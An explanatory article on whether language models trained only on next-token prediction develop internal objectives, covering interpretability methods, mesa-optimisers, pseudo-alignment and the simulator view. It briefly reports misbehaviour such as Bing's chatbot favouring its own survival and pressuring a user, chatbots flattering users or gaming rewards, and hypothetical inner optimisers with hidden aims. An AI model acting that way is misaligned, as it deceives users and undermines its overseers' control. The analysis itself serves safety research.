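# Intermediate objectives in language models trained only on next-token prediction: whether they arise and how to tell

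## What a next-token predictor is and what could count as an objective inside it

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Developers train the network on a large body of existing writing, adjusting it step by step until its probabilities fit that writing well. They don't write a goal into the network at this stage, and the training scores only its predictions. But predicting human writing takes many internal mechanisms, and some of them might be directed at objectives of their own. Such an objective could be as small as ending a line of verse on a particular rhyme word, or as large as a goal of the model's own that persists from one text to the next.

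Researchers in AI safety and in interpretability (the study of what networks compute internally) disagree about how much of this happens. Part of the disagreement is about evidence, but a fair part comes from people using "objective" to mean at least four different things.

### Tokens, loss and the training text

Models work on tokens, which are mostly words and fragments of words. Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, explain why with the sentence "My grandma makes the best apple pie.", which has 36 characters but only seven words. Splitting text into characters makes sequences very long, while splitting it into words requires a huge vocabulary and leaves no way to handle new words. The vocabulary therefore contains common words, fragments such as "ing" and "pre", and all single characters.

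The measure of prediction is the next-token loss: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. For a text of T tokens and a network with parameters θ (its adjustable numbers, billions of them in a large model), this is

L(θ) = −(1/T) Σₜ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.25, the loss at that token is −ln 0.25 = 1.39 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). At 0.9 the loss falls to 0.11, and at 0.01 it rises to 4.61. The loss depends only on this probability, so predicting a good synonym or a true statement lowers it only so far as doing so makes the actual next token more probable.

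Training lowers the loss by gradient descent, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes in an explainer as a cycle of guessing, checking and updating. The update is θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where the gradient ∇L(θ) measures how the loss would change with each parameter. Each update moves every parameter a small step, of a size set by η, in the direction that lowers the loss. For example, when the model gives the right token a probability of 0.25, the derivative of the loss with respect to that token's score is 0.25 − 1 = −0.75, so the update raises that score. It lowers every other token's score in proportion to the probability the model gave that token. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes the gradient, uses these derivatives to calculate how to adjust every parameter that contributed to the scores.

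During training, the text is fixed. Suppose it is "Mary had a little lamb", and after "Mary had a" the network puts most of its probability on "dog". The loss at that position is high, but at the next position the network still receives the true words, "Mary had a little". Researchers call this teacher forcing, and *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) notes that it lets training process many positions in parallel. During generation, the model instead samples a token, the program appends it to the text, and the model predicts the next token from the extended text. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) objects that people often conflate these two phases. The difference matters for the question of objectives because the network's outputs during training never alter the text that follows. The loss at a late token can still adjust what the network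 computes at earlier positions, but not through any effect of the network's own word choices on the text.

### One forward pass

A forward pass is one run of the network, which takes the text so far and produces probabilities for the next token. Almost all large language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A pass through a transformer starts with the embedding step, in which the network looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in a learned table. In the classic design, it then adds a second vector for the token's position in the sequence.

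From here on each position has its own running vector, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. It may be a few hundred numbers long in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. The layers, of which GPT-3 has 96, do not replace this vector. Each layer takes it as input, computes something from it and adds the result back, in two steps:

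x′ = x + Attention(x)

x″ = x′ + FeedForward(x′)

Whatever one layer has added therefore stays available to all the later ones, unless some layer cancels it.

The attention step moves information between positions, using several "heads" that work in parallel. Each head computes a query vector at the current position, and a key and a value at that position and every earlier one. A mask excludes later positions. The head compares the query with each key, turns the results into weights that sum to one (an operation called softmax), and adds the weighted sum of the values to the current position's stream. The feed-forward step works on each position separately. It uses a matrix to map the vector to a larger set of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each neuron's value, and uses a second matrix to map the result back to the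 stream's size. The simplest such function, ReLU, sets negative values to zero. After the last layer, another matrix, the unembedding, turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that, because of this adding, the final scores are approximately a sum of separate contributions, one from each attention head, one from each feed-forward block, and one from the original embedding. Researchers can therefore estimate how much a particular component contributed to a particular word's score.

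Most of the arithmetic in a pass is matrix multiplication, but a hundred purely linear layers could compute no more than one, because two linear maps in a row, W₂(W₁x), equal the single map (W₂W₁)x. Elhage and colleagues consider the extreme case, a transformer with no layers between embedding and unembedding. Its two matrices multiply into one table, which can at best record which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

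The softmax in attention, the nonlinear activation function in the feed-forward neurons, and a normalisation step that rescales the vector by its own spread prevent the collapse. (Attention would be nonlinear even without its softmax, because it multiplies quantities that each depend on the input.) Nonlinearity lets the network detect when two conditions both hold. Let *a* and *b* each be 1 if some condition holds and 0 if it does not. Then ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1) is 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. A linear map cannot do this, even with a constant added, because if its output is 0 when neither condition holds and when either holds alone, it is also 0 when both hold. Writing towards a target constantly requires detecting such combinations, because the right next word depends jointly on the target and the words already there.

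*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden) shows that a language model's computation on one fixed input can be written as a set of matrices, one per input token. Golden obtains them by freezing every non-linear term at the value it took during the run. The matrices reproduce the model's output vector with a relative error below 10⁻¹³, in models up to Qwen 3 14B, but they fail even for nearby inputs. A language model is therefore "just linear algebra" only for one input at a time. The interesting computation lies in how the matrices change with the text, and an objective at work in a forward pass would have to affect how they change.

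### Reading activations and changing them

To ask whether a network represents a target, we need some idea of what a representation looks like. Researchers usually work from the linear representation hypothesis, that a concept corresponds to a direction φ in the space of activations (the numbers the network computes as it runs). Under this hypothesis, the projection of the activation vector *h* onto φ measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding more of φ to *h* pushes the output towards the concept. The standard example is that the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly parallel to the step from "man" to "woman".

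In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) study a simplified setting in which hidden yes-or-no concepts connect the context with the next token. They prove that next-token loss and gradient descent together favour the parallel arrangement, and they confirm some of the theory's predictions on LLaMA-2. Training itself may therefore tend to produce directions.

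In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) separate a weak version of the idea (some concepts are directions) from a strong one (all are). They find good support for the weak version and substantial counter-evidence to the strong one, including algorithms that rely on non-linear transformations and features spread over several interacting subspaces. An objective such as a word the model is heading for could lie along one direction, but a procedure that runs across several layers need not, so a search for directions could miss it.

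The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from a network's activations. Sometimes a single neuron is enough. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes a 2017 experiment in which Alec Radford and colleagues trained an older, recurrent type of network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews. The value of one neuron distinguished favourable reviews from unfavourable ones with 92% accuracy, although the network was never trained on star ratings.

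A successful probe shows that the information is present in the network's representations, but not that the network uses it. If the probe is itself a flexible network, it may be computing the answer rather than reading it from the representations, so Barez and colleagues recommend using simple probes and comparing them with probes fitted to random representations. A failed probe also doesn't show that the information is missing.

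To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers have to intervene causally by changing an activation and observing how the output changes. They do this in three ways.

- They remove something. For a probe direction *w* of length one, they replace *h* with *h* − (*h*·*w*)*w*, which deletes that component and leaves the rest. If the behaviour degrades, the component probably played a part in it. If nothing happens, the result is ambiguous, since the network may hold the same information in another place.
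- They amplify something, usually by adding a multiple of a direction, which goes by the name of steering. When Radford's team fixed the sentiment neuron at its highest or lowest value, the reviews that the network generated came out favourable or unfavourable accordingly.
- They swap something. In activation patching, an activation from a run on one text goes into a run on another. If the output shifts towards what the first text called for, the network uses what that activation carries.

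Probes and interventions can give different results. *Where's the Plan?* (2026), a study of open models, calls information "planning-compatible" if a probe succeeds and a site "causally active" only if patching succeeds there. In most of the models it tests, the two occur at different tokens.

A probe also requires the researcher to guess in advance which concept to look for, but a sparse autoencoder does not. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, apparently because networks pack more concepts into a vector than it has dimensions. A sparse autoencoder is therefore trained, as a second, smaller network, to rebuild each activation vector from a long list of candidate features, using only a few at a time. In symbols, *h* ≈ *Dz*, where the columns of *D* are the features and nearly all entries of *z* are zero. Researchers or other models then label each feature by looking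 at the texts that activate it most.

Researchers can connect such features into a circuit, a graph whose arrows show which parts of the computation feed which others. One current method replaces the model's feed-forward blocks with sparse approximations and traces how features influence one another and the output for a single prompt. The replacements don't match the original blocks exactly, and a graph for one prompt may not hold for another. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of behavioural variance, so the model may also use a second mechanism that the graph does not show.

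### Four things "an objective" can mean

The training program computes the next-token loss from the network's output, so the loss is not part of the model, and it plays no role after training ends. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimised to do from what it optimises for, if anything. A bottle cap, for example, is optimised to keep water in but does not optimise for anything itself. Every language model is optimised to predict. The open question is whether it also contains intermediate objectives, meaning targets that the network represents and works towards in its computation but that are not part of the loss.

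The most local kind of objective is a planned target, a later word or concept that the network represents early and that shapes the words before it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model that already represents "accountant" can write "an" instead of "a". Its criterion is an internal representation of the later word that causes the model to write that word. *What's the plan?* (2026) also requires that the words in between make the target more likely. Without this condition, a "target" might be only an early guess. Even with it, a planned target means only that information about a later token exists ahead of time and has effects. That information may disappear as soon as the model writes the word.

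An in-context objective is a quantity that the forward pass itself reduces or increases while it processes one text. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments in which transformers trained to continue synthetic number sequences appear to reduce, layer by layer, the squared error of a simple linear predictor fitted to the sequence so far. Such an objective requires a measure of better and worse and a procedure for improving on that measure, whereas a planned target requires only that the network hold one word in place. The claim is still narrow, because the quantity concerns only the current sequence and reducing it helps the network predict, which is consistent with the training loss.

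A represented goal is the goal of a writer or character, which the model infers from the text and uses to predict what that person does next. Given a letter from a tenant whose landlord has kept the deposit, a model continues with a demand for payment because it has inferred what the tenant wants. Calling this a represented goal adds the claim that the network represents an outcome somebody wants, in the world or in a story, and connects it with what that person would do or write to get it. The goal remains the tenant's, and the same model would use the landlord's goal if it were given the landlord's reply to continue. Andreas argues that language models infer such goals, if only approximately, and that a model trained on many authors is not, as a whole, an agent with any one author's outlook.

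A standing objective would be an aim of the model itself. Unlike a goal that the model only represents, it would persist across texts and characters and guide the output even where this makes the model's predictions less accurate. A hypothetical example is a model that tilts its probabilities towards text that praises AI systems, in recipes and court reports alike. If two continuations are equally likely and the model gives the one it favours a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.5, its expected loss at that token rises by about 0.02 nats. This increase is small, but gradient descent tends to reduce it wherever such cases occur in the training text.

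Evidence for one of these senses of "objective" does not carry over to the others. A network could plan its rhymes and model its characters' wishes without having an aim of its own. The term "mesa-optimiser" makes the senses easier to confuse. Hubinger and colleagues coined it for a learned system that searches over options by a criterion it represents explicitly, which can more plainly be called an inner optimiser. They worried that this criterion might differ from the one its developers trained it on. Von Oswald and colleagues use the same word for a procedure that fits a linear predictor. A planned target may involve no search at all. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is enough to produce coherent standing objectives, but they say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

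### Base models and models trained further

A base model is a language model trained only on next-token prediction. It makes a poor assistant because it continues text and does not reliably follow instructions. In CSET's example, a base model politely asked to write a Python function that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit would probably not return a useful answer. The chatbots most people know have had further training. Instruction tuning trains the model on examples of requests with good responses. Reinforcement learning has the model generate whole responses and adjusts it according to a reward for the result.

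During reinforcement learning, the model's own words become part of its later input, and its final score depends on what they led to, so its output has consequences within training. An aim found in a chatbot may have come from this stage, in which case it isn't evidence about what next-token prediction produces. Barez and colleagues note that many worrying behaviours, such as flattering the user or gaming the reward, arise during this later training.

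Models trained only on next-token prediction are easy to confuse with models that had further training. The CSET explainer illustrates next-word prediction with output from text-davinci-003, and the opening examples in Andreas come from text-davinci-002. Both are versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions. According to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, the first causal evidence that models plan words came from closed models, which outsiders cannot compare with their base versions.

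When both a base model and a further-trained version of it are available, researchers can run the same test on each. If an intermediate objective shows up in the base model, next-token training was enough to produce it. If it shows up only in the further-trained version, the later training is the likelier source, though the base model may already have had most of the components. Tools for comparing the two models, usually built on sparse features, produce false alarms. Further training can rotate the direction that represents a concept, and current methods cannot distinguish a rotated old feature from a new one.

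## The case that a pure predictor has no objectives of its own

People who think that a base model has no objectives of its own deny that it has a standing objective. They grant that it can write like something that has objectives, as in a convincing letter from a blackmailer, and perhaps that it represents what the blackmailer wants. They can also accept planned targets and in-context objectives, since both can serve prediction. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

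1. The loss has no term for anything that happens in the world after someone reads the output.
2. The training text is fixed, so a computation that tried to influence later text gained nothing by it.
3. An inner aim makes a difference only if it changes the output, and any change away from the best prediction raises the expected loss. Gradient descent therefore removes it.
4. If the output still looks goal-directed, the goal belongs to a writer or character whom the model is predicting.

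The claim that an inner aim raises the loss has a simple mathematical basis. Let *p* be the true distribution of the next token in some context and *q* the model's prediction. The expected loss is then

H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(p) is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can reduce. KL(p ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise. A model with the lowest possible loss therefore can't skew its output towards anything, at least on text like its training text. However, the loss constrains only the model's outputs on such text, and many different computations can produce the same outputs.

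### Characters with goals

The forum post *No, really, it predicts next tokens* is one of the strongest statements of this view. Its author, who disclaims any expertise in the field, writes: "Masks (can) have goals. The model predicts next tokens." A mask here is whatever character the text currently calls for. The post imagines that someone will shut the model off forever unless its next token is "no", and that the network contains this information. According to the post, the model would still output "no" only if the character would. If the character would answer "never gonna give you up", the model outputs the first token of that answer and someone shuts it off. The post also claims that a model able to solve a problem far beyond human reach would still write a fumbling human attempt if that were the likelier continuation.

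A reader tried a version of this on ChatGPT and GPT-4, telling them to play a Rick Astley fan who answers everything in lyrics. When threatened with shutdown, the chatbot answered "no" about two thirds of the time. Other readers suggested that it had taken the threat as an order to ignore the earlier instruction, or that it was playing a fan who would rather not be shut down. Chatbots are trained further after next-token prediction, so the result is weak evidence about base models. But it shows that the view is hard to refute from output alone, because for almost any text, one can describe a character who would have written it.

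The same problem comes up when a critic of the post objects that finding a good chess move requires something like internal search. The author replies that the mask does the searching, and suspects that the two of them define "mask" differently. If the word covers every computation that helps prediction, it is nearly true by definition that all goals belong to masks. The substantive claim is the narrower one that nothing in the network pulls the output away from the best prediction.

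Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) state this view more carefully in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. They borrow the idea of a simulator from a pseudonymous 2022 forum essay, which compared the network to the laws of physics and its characters to the things those laws govern. Two chess players both obey the laws of physics, but those laws don't include the goal of either player winning. In the paper, the simulator consists of the base model, the procedure that samples tokens from it, and the user interface. They write that it has "no agency of its own, not even in a degraded sense", and no beliefs, preferences or goals.

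On this picture the model doesn't settle on one character. It behaves as if it held a distribution over characters *c* that fit the text so far:

p(next | text) = Σ_c p(c | text) · p(next | c, text)

Suppose a story contains an AI whose owner is about to switch it off, and the text so far fits a fearful AI and a calm one equally well. If the fearful AI would plead with probability 0.8 and the calm one with probability 0.1, the model gives pleading a probability of 0.45. If an earlier line had made the fearful AI 90% likely, that probability would be 0.73. Any preference about being switched off belongs to one of the characters, and the text determines how likely each character is. This calculation describes only the model's behaviour, and Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether the network represents the characters explicitly.

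The best illustration of this view is the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks questions about it, then gives up and asks for the answer. If the user regenerates the last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits all its earlier answers. The text before that reply is identical both times, and so are the activations computed from it, so if the network had committed to one object early on, it should name the same object each time. The game is only an analogy, though, because a model could be uncommitted about an object, or about which character it is playing, and still have a slight preference that affects all its characters.

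The role-play view also offers an explanation for cases that alarmed people in 2023, such as Microsoft's Bing chatbot telling a user that it would probably choose its own survival over his. The training text is full of people who want to live and fictional machines that attack humans to protect themselves, so a model given a threatening conversation may well continue it in a similar way. Shanahan and colleagues still warn that role-played actions have real consequences if a chatbot can send email or move money. They also limit their claim to base models, and say that after reinforcement learning the distinction between simulator and character may start to break down.

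The 2022 essay also argues that the model is not an agent whose single goal is to predict accurately. Such an agent would be expected to seek text that is easier to predict and to resist being switched off. Training on fixed text encourages neither behavior. The essay contrasts this with a generative adversarial network, in which one network makes images and a second is trained to tell them from real ones. The first network influences what it will be judged on. For example, one that drew anime characters always hid their hands, which are hard to draw.

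But the essay calls the model a simulator only insofar as the model is "inner-aligned", meaning that its internal computation serves prediction. The role-play paper attaches no such condition when it denies that base models have goals. It supports that denial by describing how developers train and use these models, and it includes no measurements of what happens inside them.

### Building a predictor without goals

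A proposal from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors often sounds like the same view, but it concerns a predictor they want to build, called Scientist AI, and they don't claim that current base models lack goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model that imitates human text imitates agents with goals, and that those goals can affect its output even when the prompt doesn't mention them. In a talk later that year, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) also used the comparison with physics, but only to argue that researchers should be able to train a predictor like Scientist AI. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the organisation developing the idea, contrasts the planned system with chatbots rather than base models, on the grounds that training assistants to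 please users makes them "care" about the consequences of their outputs.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, describes the design in more detail. It proposes first converting the training text into statements marked either as facts or as things that somebody said. A claim on a flat-earth website would be recorded as something the site said, and whether the claim is true would be a separate unknown. The predictor learns to estimate the probability of any statement, given the data and some context. Its training has to be "consequence-invariant", meaning that the objective, the update rule and the choice of which saved version to keep may not depend on the effects of using the predictions.

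Ordinary next-token training comes close to meeting that condition, as long as developers don't choose between versions of a model by their effects on users. The two systems differ more in what they learn to predict. A base model predicts what a person would write next, and people write to achieve goals. The 2026 paper says that imitating human writing "plausibly leads to imitating human drives", and its predictor would not start from an existing language model.

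How would they keep hidden aims out? The 2025 paper argues that the system should favour short theories of the world, and that a theory with a hidden agenda has to be longer. Ten extra bits would make it 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times less probable before any data came in. Working out a secret plan would also use computation that the system needs for predicting. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues add a bound on the chance that training ends in a dangerous predictor:

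P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share that dangerous predictors make up, before training, of any group of predictors with about the same loss. C is the most by which training can multiply that share. For illustration, if R were one in a trillion and C a thousand, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion. The authors expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated wrong answers, and C to be small because nothing in training points towards that harm.

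This position is easier to defend than the claim that training removes every aim that worsens prediction, because it requires only that training be unlikely to encounter a dangerous one. But the theorem assumes that C is finite, and the authors argue informally that it is small. They also acknowledge that an inner optimiser could still give coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. Because the bound concerns serious harm, it might not cover a mild standing preference.

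### Forecasts that make themselves true

A predictor with no preferences about the world can still affect it once people read its forecasts. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues themselves raised the problem that several different predictions may each turn out correct if the system makes them, so a purely predictive system in effect chooses which one comes true.

Suppose a bank's depositors read a model's forecast of the probability that the bank will fail this month. If the forecast is 50% or higher, they rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails with probability 99%. If it is lower, most of them stay, and the bank fails with probability 20%. An accurate forecast must equal the probability of failure after the forecast is published, so only 99% and 20% are accurate. A forecast of 60% would be wrong, because publishing it would raise the probability to 99%.

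Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but their expected losses differ. The expected loss is about 0.06 nats at 0.99 and about 0.50 nats at 0.2, because the outcome is easier to predict when the bank has a 99% chance of failing than when it has a 20% chance. A system that aimed at low future loss would therefore forecast the failure and bring it about.

Defenders of the view reply that offline training never rewarded a model for choosing forecasts that would make the future more predictable. The model may have assigned probabilities to thousands of sentences about failing banks, but those sentences already existed, and no depositor saw the probabilities and withdrew money in response. No update depended on what a forecast would cause, so training had no way to favour a mechanism for making such choices.

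This seems right as an argument about incentives, but the forecast can still affect the outcome. A model that ignores its own effect on depositors and estimates a 0.6 probability of failure from the bank's accounts will ruin the bank just as surely as a model that aimed to. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking instead for the probability of failure assuming nobody sees the answer, which leaves one correct forecast. In the 2026 version, separate code that people can audit chooses between the self-consistent forecasts, for instance by picking the one with less predicted harm. Both remedies depend on how people use the predictor, and a base model behind an ordinary text interface has neither by default.

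The 2026 paper also tries to define mathematically what it means for a predictor not to steer. In one example, a marker moves left or right along a line, and the published forecast sets the probability of a step to the right, so any forecast between ¼ and ¾ comes true. Bengio and colleagues show that a predictor which treats left and right as mirror images must forecast exactly ½ when the marker is at zero. It therefore can't steer the marker to +5 from every starting point, because that would require pushing it right at zero. But the symmetry doesn't rule out all steering. As they point out, the predictor could still keep pulling the marker back to zero.

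Another difficulty is that the training text is fixed only within a single training run. *Why Simulator AIs Want to Be Active Inference AIs* describes a hypothetical model that finds a very good way to explain a formula. Users learn the explanation and repeat it in papers and blogs, and the next model trains on those. If the new model finds the same computation, training reinforces it. Over several generations, next-token training could therefore select computations that had shifted human writing toward their own outputs. This loop is slow because each cycle takes a full training run, and an explanation can spread without any aim behind it. Still, a model's output can change the inputs to later training runs, even if it can't change those of the run that produced the model. The 2026 design doesn't prevent this loop, because it lets observed consequences enter a later run's dataset as ordinary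 records.

### How much training removes

The argument depends most on the claim that gradient descent removes every inner aim that makes predictions less accurate, but the loss of accuracy can be very small. When two continuations are equally likely and the model shifts its probability for one of them by ε, the expected loss at that token rises by about 2ε². A shift from 0.5 to 0.6 adds about 0.02 nats, as in the earlier example, while a shift from 0.5 to 0.51 adds only 0.0002. If the larger shift happens once in a million tokens, it adds about 2 × 10⁻⁸ nats to the average loss, which leaves training very little to correct. An aim that affects the output only in situations missing from the training text does not raise the training loss.

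The post acknowledges that this is the weak point. A footnote calls an inner optimiser that makes the output deviate from prediction unlikely when a single process trains the whole model offline, because training has optimised every part of the network so heavily for prediction. It makes this claim less confidently for systems that learn by interacting with the world or whose parts are trained separately. Heavy optimisation is a reason to expect large and frequent deviations to disappear, but a much weaker reason to expect small or rare ones to, and neither the post nor the role-play paper measures how small or rare an aim must be to survive.

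## The case that prediction can build objectives inside the model

People write to get something done, such as winning a refund or a vote, and their goals affect which words they choose. To predict those words well, a network has to track where the text is heading. Some researchers argue that training a network to do this can produce procedures inside it that choose among options by some criterion, and so give it objectives that are not in the loss function.

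For example, suppose the training text includes millions of chess games in written notation. Twenty moves in, most games have reached a position that appears nowhere else in the text, so the network can't predict the next move from memory. Strong players choose a move with later moves in mind, so the network predicts better if it takes those later moves into account too. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* uses chess to argue that next-token training rewards thinking about the future.

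A network's limited size also favors learning a method over memorizing answers. There are a million sums of two whole numbers between 0 and 999, and a table of the answers, at 11 bits each, takes 11 million bits. The schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying takes far fewer, and it works for sums that the text doesn't contain. A network that learns the method can use the parameters it saves to predict something else.

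Many general methods involve no objective. Carrying a digit when adding numbers, for example, doesn't involve comparing options. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes another example, which Anthropic's researchers found in their model Claude. To predict where a line of text will break, Claude represents quantities such as the number of characters so far along helix-shaped curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the curves. This is a general procedure for counting, but it doesn't rank anything as better or worse.

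Chess is a better candidate. Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that a network trained to play chess well without a hand-written tree search would plausibly have to learn something like one itself. The best programs for chess, Go and shogi at the time combined learned heuristics with hand-written search. Training a network to predict strong players' moves creates similar pressure to learn search. If the network did learn to search, it would need a criterion for ranking moves, such as the winning chances of the side to move. That criterion would be stored in the weights, and it would differ from the loss because the best move is the wrong prediction whenever a player blunders.

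This argument is uncertain because a network might predict chess moves fairly well from many pattern-based rules, without comparing moves at all. The argument includes no estimate of how much less accurate such a network would be than one that does compare them.

People also draw conclusions of very different strength from this argument. The weakest is that a base model contains local objectives that serve prediction, like the criterion in the chess search. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* supports this conclusion, and researchers have reported experimental evidence for it, including models that plan rhyme words in advance and networks that appear to optimise in context. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has raised the stronger possibility that models absorb goals from the people who wrote their training text. Hubinger and colleagues are concerned about an inner optimiser whose objective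 would persist and might conflict with the one it was trained on.

### "Only matrix multiplication"

The operations that a system is built from don't determine which procedures it can run, so even a complete list of a language model's operations wouldn't settle whether it has objectives. A common reply to these claims is that a language model only multiplies matrices, and that matrix multiplication can't want anything. The first part of that reply is also literally false, because the model depends on nonlinear steps between the multiplications.

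The lecture notes *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) build logic gates from perceptrons, then logic circuits from the gates. A perceptron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the sum passes a threshold. For example, a perceptron that outputs 1 whenever 1.5 − *a* − *b* is positive gives 0 only if both *a* and *b* are 1. This is a NAND gate, and any logic circuit can be built from NAND gates alone. A chess engine that searches millions of positions runs on circuits of this kind. Since the engine performs a search even though its circuits are only logic gates, the fact that a language model is "only matrix multiplication" doesn't show that it performs no search.

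The same fact doesn't support the claim that a model has objectives, because a spam filter and a network with random weights may use exactly the same operations without searching for anything.

A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps a network can compute in it. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so it can't finish a thousand-step procedure in one pass if each step depends on the last. The model could still do many steps in parallel, or write intermediate results into the text and continue from them. The limit on sequential steps is a better reason to doubt that a forward pass contains a deep search than any argument about matrices.

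*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* responds to the related objection that a model is "just a next-token predictor". Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, but a person working on a maths problem isn't thinking about either, and a monk can choose celibacy with a brain that evolution produced. Similarly, training can select a network for prediction without making its internal steps about prediction.

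The comparison with evolution shows that a system's internal criteria can differ from the criterion that shaped it. It is weaker evidence that prediction alone produces drives, because evolution selected our ancestors according to what their actions led to, and a base model trained on fixed text is not selected that way.

### Goals absorbed from writers

In a 2023 CNN interview, Russell said that nobody knew whether large language models "have their own internal goals that they've learned", or what those goals might be. He reasoned that because developers train the models to imitate human linguistic behaviour, and the people who produced it had purposes, the natural result is "an entity with similar kinds of goals".

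*Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, given to a US Senate subcommittee, describes how learning to imitate human writing could give a model goals. Each word a person writes is a decision guided by higher-level goals, such as persuading a reader, winning office or getting somebody to marry them. A model that learns to imitate these decisions may learn a "mode" for each goal, much as a multilingual model learns a mode for each language from mixed text. Russell expects that once something in a conversation activates a mode, the model will choose its outputs to achieve the corresponding goal.

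Russell's example is the conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for the journalist Kevin Roose. Roose tried to change the subject to garden rakes and programming languages, but the chatbot kept returning to why he should leave his wife. This fits Russell's account, but a model predicting a lovesick character would also keep returning to the subject. The chatbot was also a commercial product, so the episode can't show what next-token training does by itself.

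A model that only predicts a persuader writes what such a person would probably write, including the arguments that don't work. A model with a persuasion goal would instead write whatever was most likely to persuade its particular reader, even if no human persuader would have thought of it. In ordinary text these outputs largely overlap, because writers already choose words they expect to work.

Millions of people wrote the training text for perhaps thousands of purposes, and Russell says that the goals a model acquires from it need not be consistent. The same model might try to persuade one user that global warming is a serious threat and another that it is a hoax. So even if he is right about the modes, a model could have many goals without having a standing objective.

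### Inner optimisers

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that searches over options using a criterion it represents explicitly. Gradient descent fits this definition, and they call it the base optimiser and its criterion the base objective. If the network it trains is also an optimiser, they call the network a mesa-optimiser and its criterion the mesa-objective. They stress that the mesa-optimiser is the network itself, not a smaller agent inside it.

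The relation between the two levels is

θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ stands for the parameters and π for the policy, which is how the network responds to its inputs. The network selects the policy that scores highest on O_mesa, and training selects the parameters whose policy scores highest on O_base. For a language model, O_base is minus the next-token loss. Training does not measure O_mesa, so any inner objective that produces good enough outputs on the training data can persist.

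Hubinger et al. (2019) illustrate the danger with an agent trained to find doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things do equally well there. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent that seeks red things will navigate competently to the red objects instead of the doors. They call such a system pseudo-aligned, and expect pseudo-alignment to be common among inner optimisers because many objectives fit any limited set of training situations and some are simpler than the intended one.

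Why would training produce an inner optimiser at all? Part of their answer is a toy model. Let *P* be the optimisation that training can supply, in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. There are *N* situations, each of which needs a different policy. The network performs *x* bits of optimisation for itself in each situation, and producing a network that can do this costs training *f*(*x*) bits. Training spreads the rest over all *N* situations, so each one receives a total of

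(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose *P* is 10,000 and *f*(*x*) = *x*². With 10 situations, the best value of *x* is 5, and the network's own search supplies 5 of about 1,000 bits. With 100 situations, the best value is 50, and the search supplies 50 of 125 bits. With 200, it is 100, and the search supplies all 100 bits. The more varied the task, the more useful it is to build a network that does its own search. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model rests on many questionable assumptions. The assumption that each situation needs a completely different policy is a poor one for text, since the same grammar and many of the same facts help almost everywhere.

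Several of the other conditions Hubinger and colleagues name do fit language models. A search procedure can be much shorter than a list of the answers it would find, so a preference for simple solutions favours search, as does pressure to use limited parameters efficiently. Large networks can also represent more algorithms, including ones that search. Human behaviour in the training data may matter most. People often optimise, so predicting them may involve reasoning about optimisation, and a system that can do this can probably use the same machinery to do its own optimising. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that predicting human behaviour might even require a process similar to human judgment, "complete with internal motives".

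But some of their conditions make learned search less likely. A forward pass has limited running time, which favours heuristics that training has worked out in advance. Memory between steps would ease this limit, and a transformer has some, because later positions can attend to what it computed at earlier ones. Developers also use far more computation to train a network than to run it once, which again favours heuristics. Finally, gradient descent has to be able to reach the search procedure through small changes that each improve the loss. Part of a search algorithm may not improve the loss, so training might never assemble a complete one.

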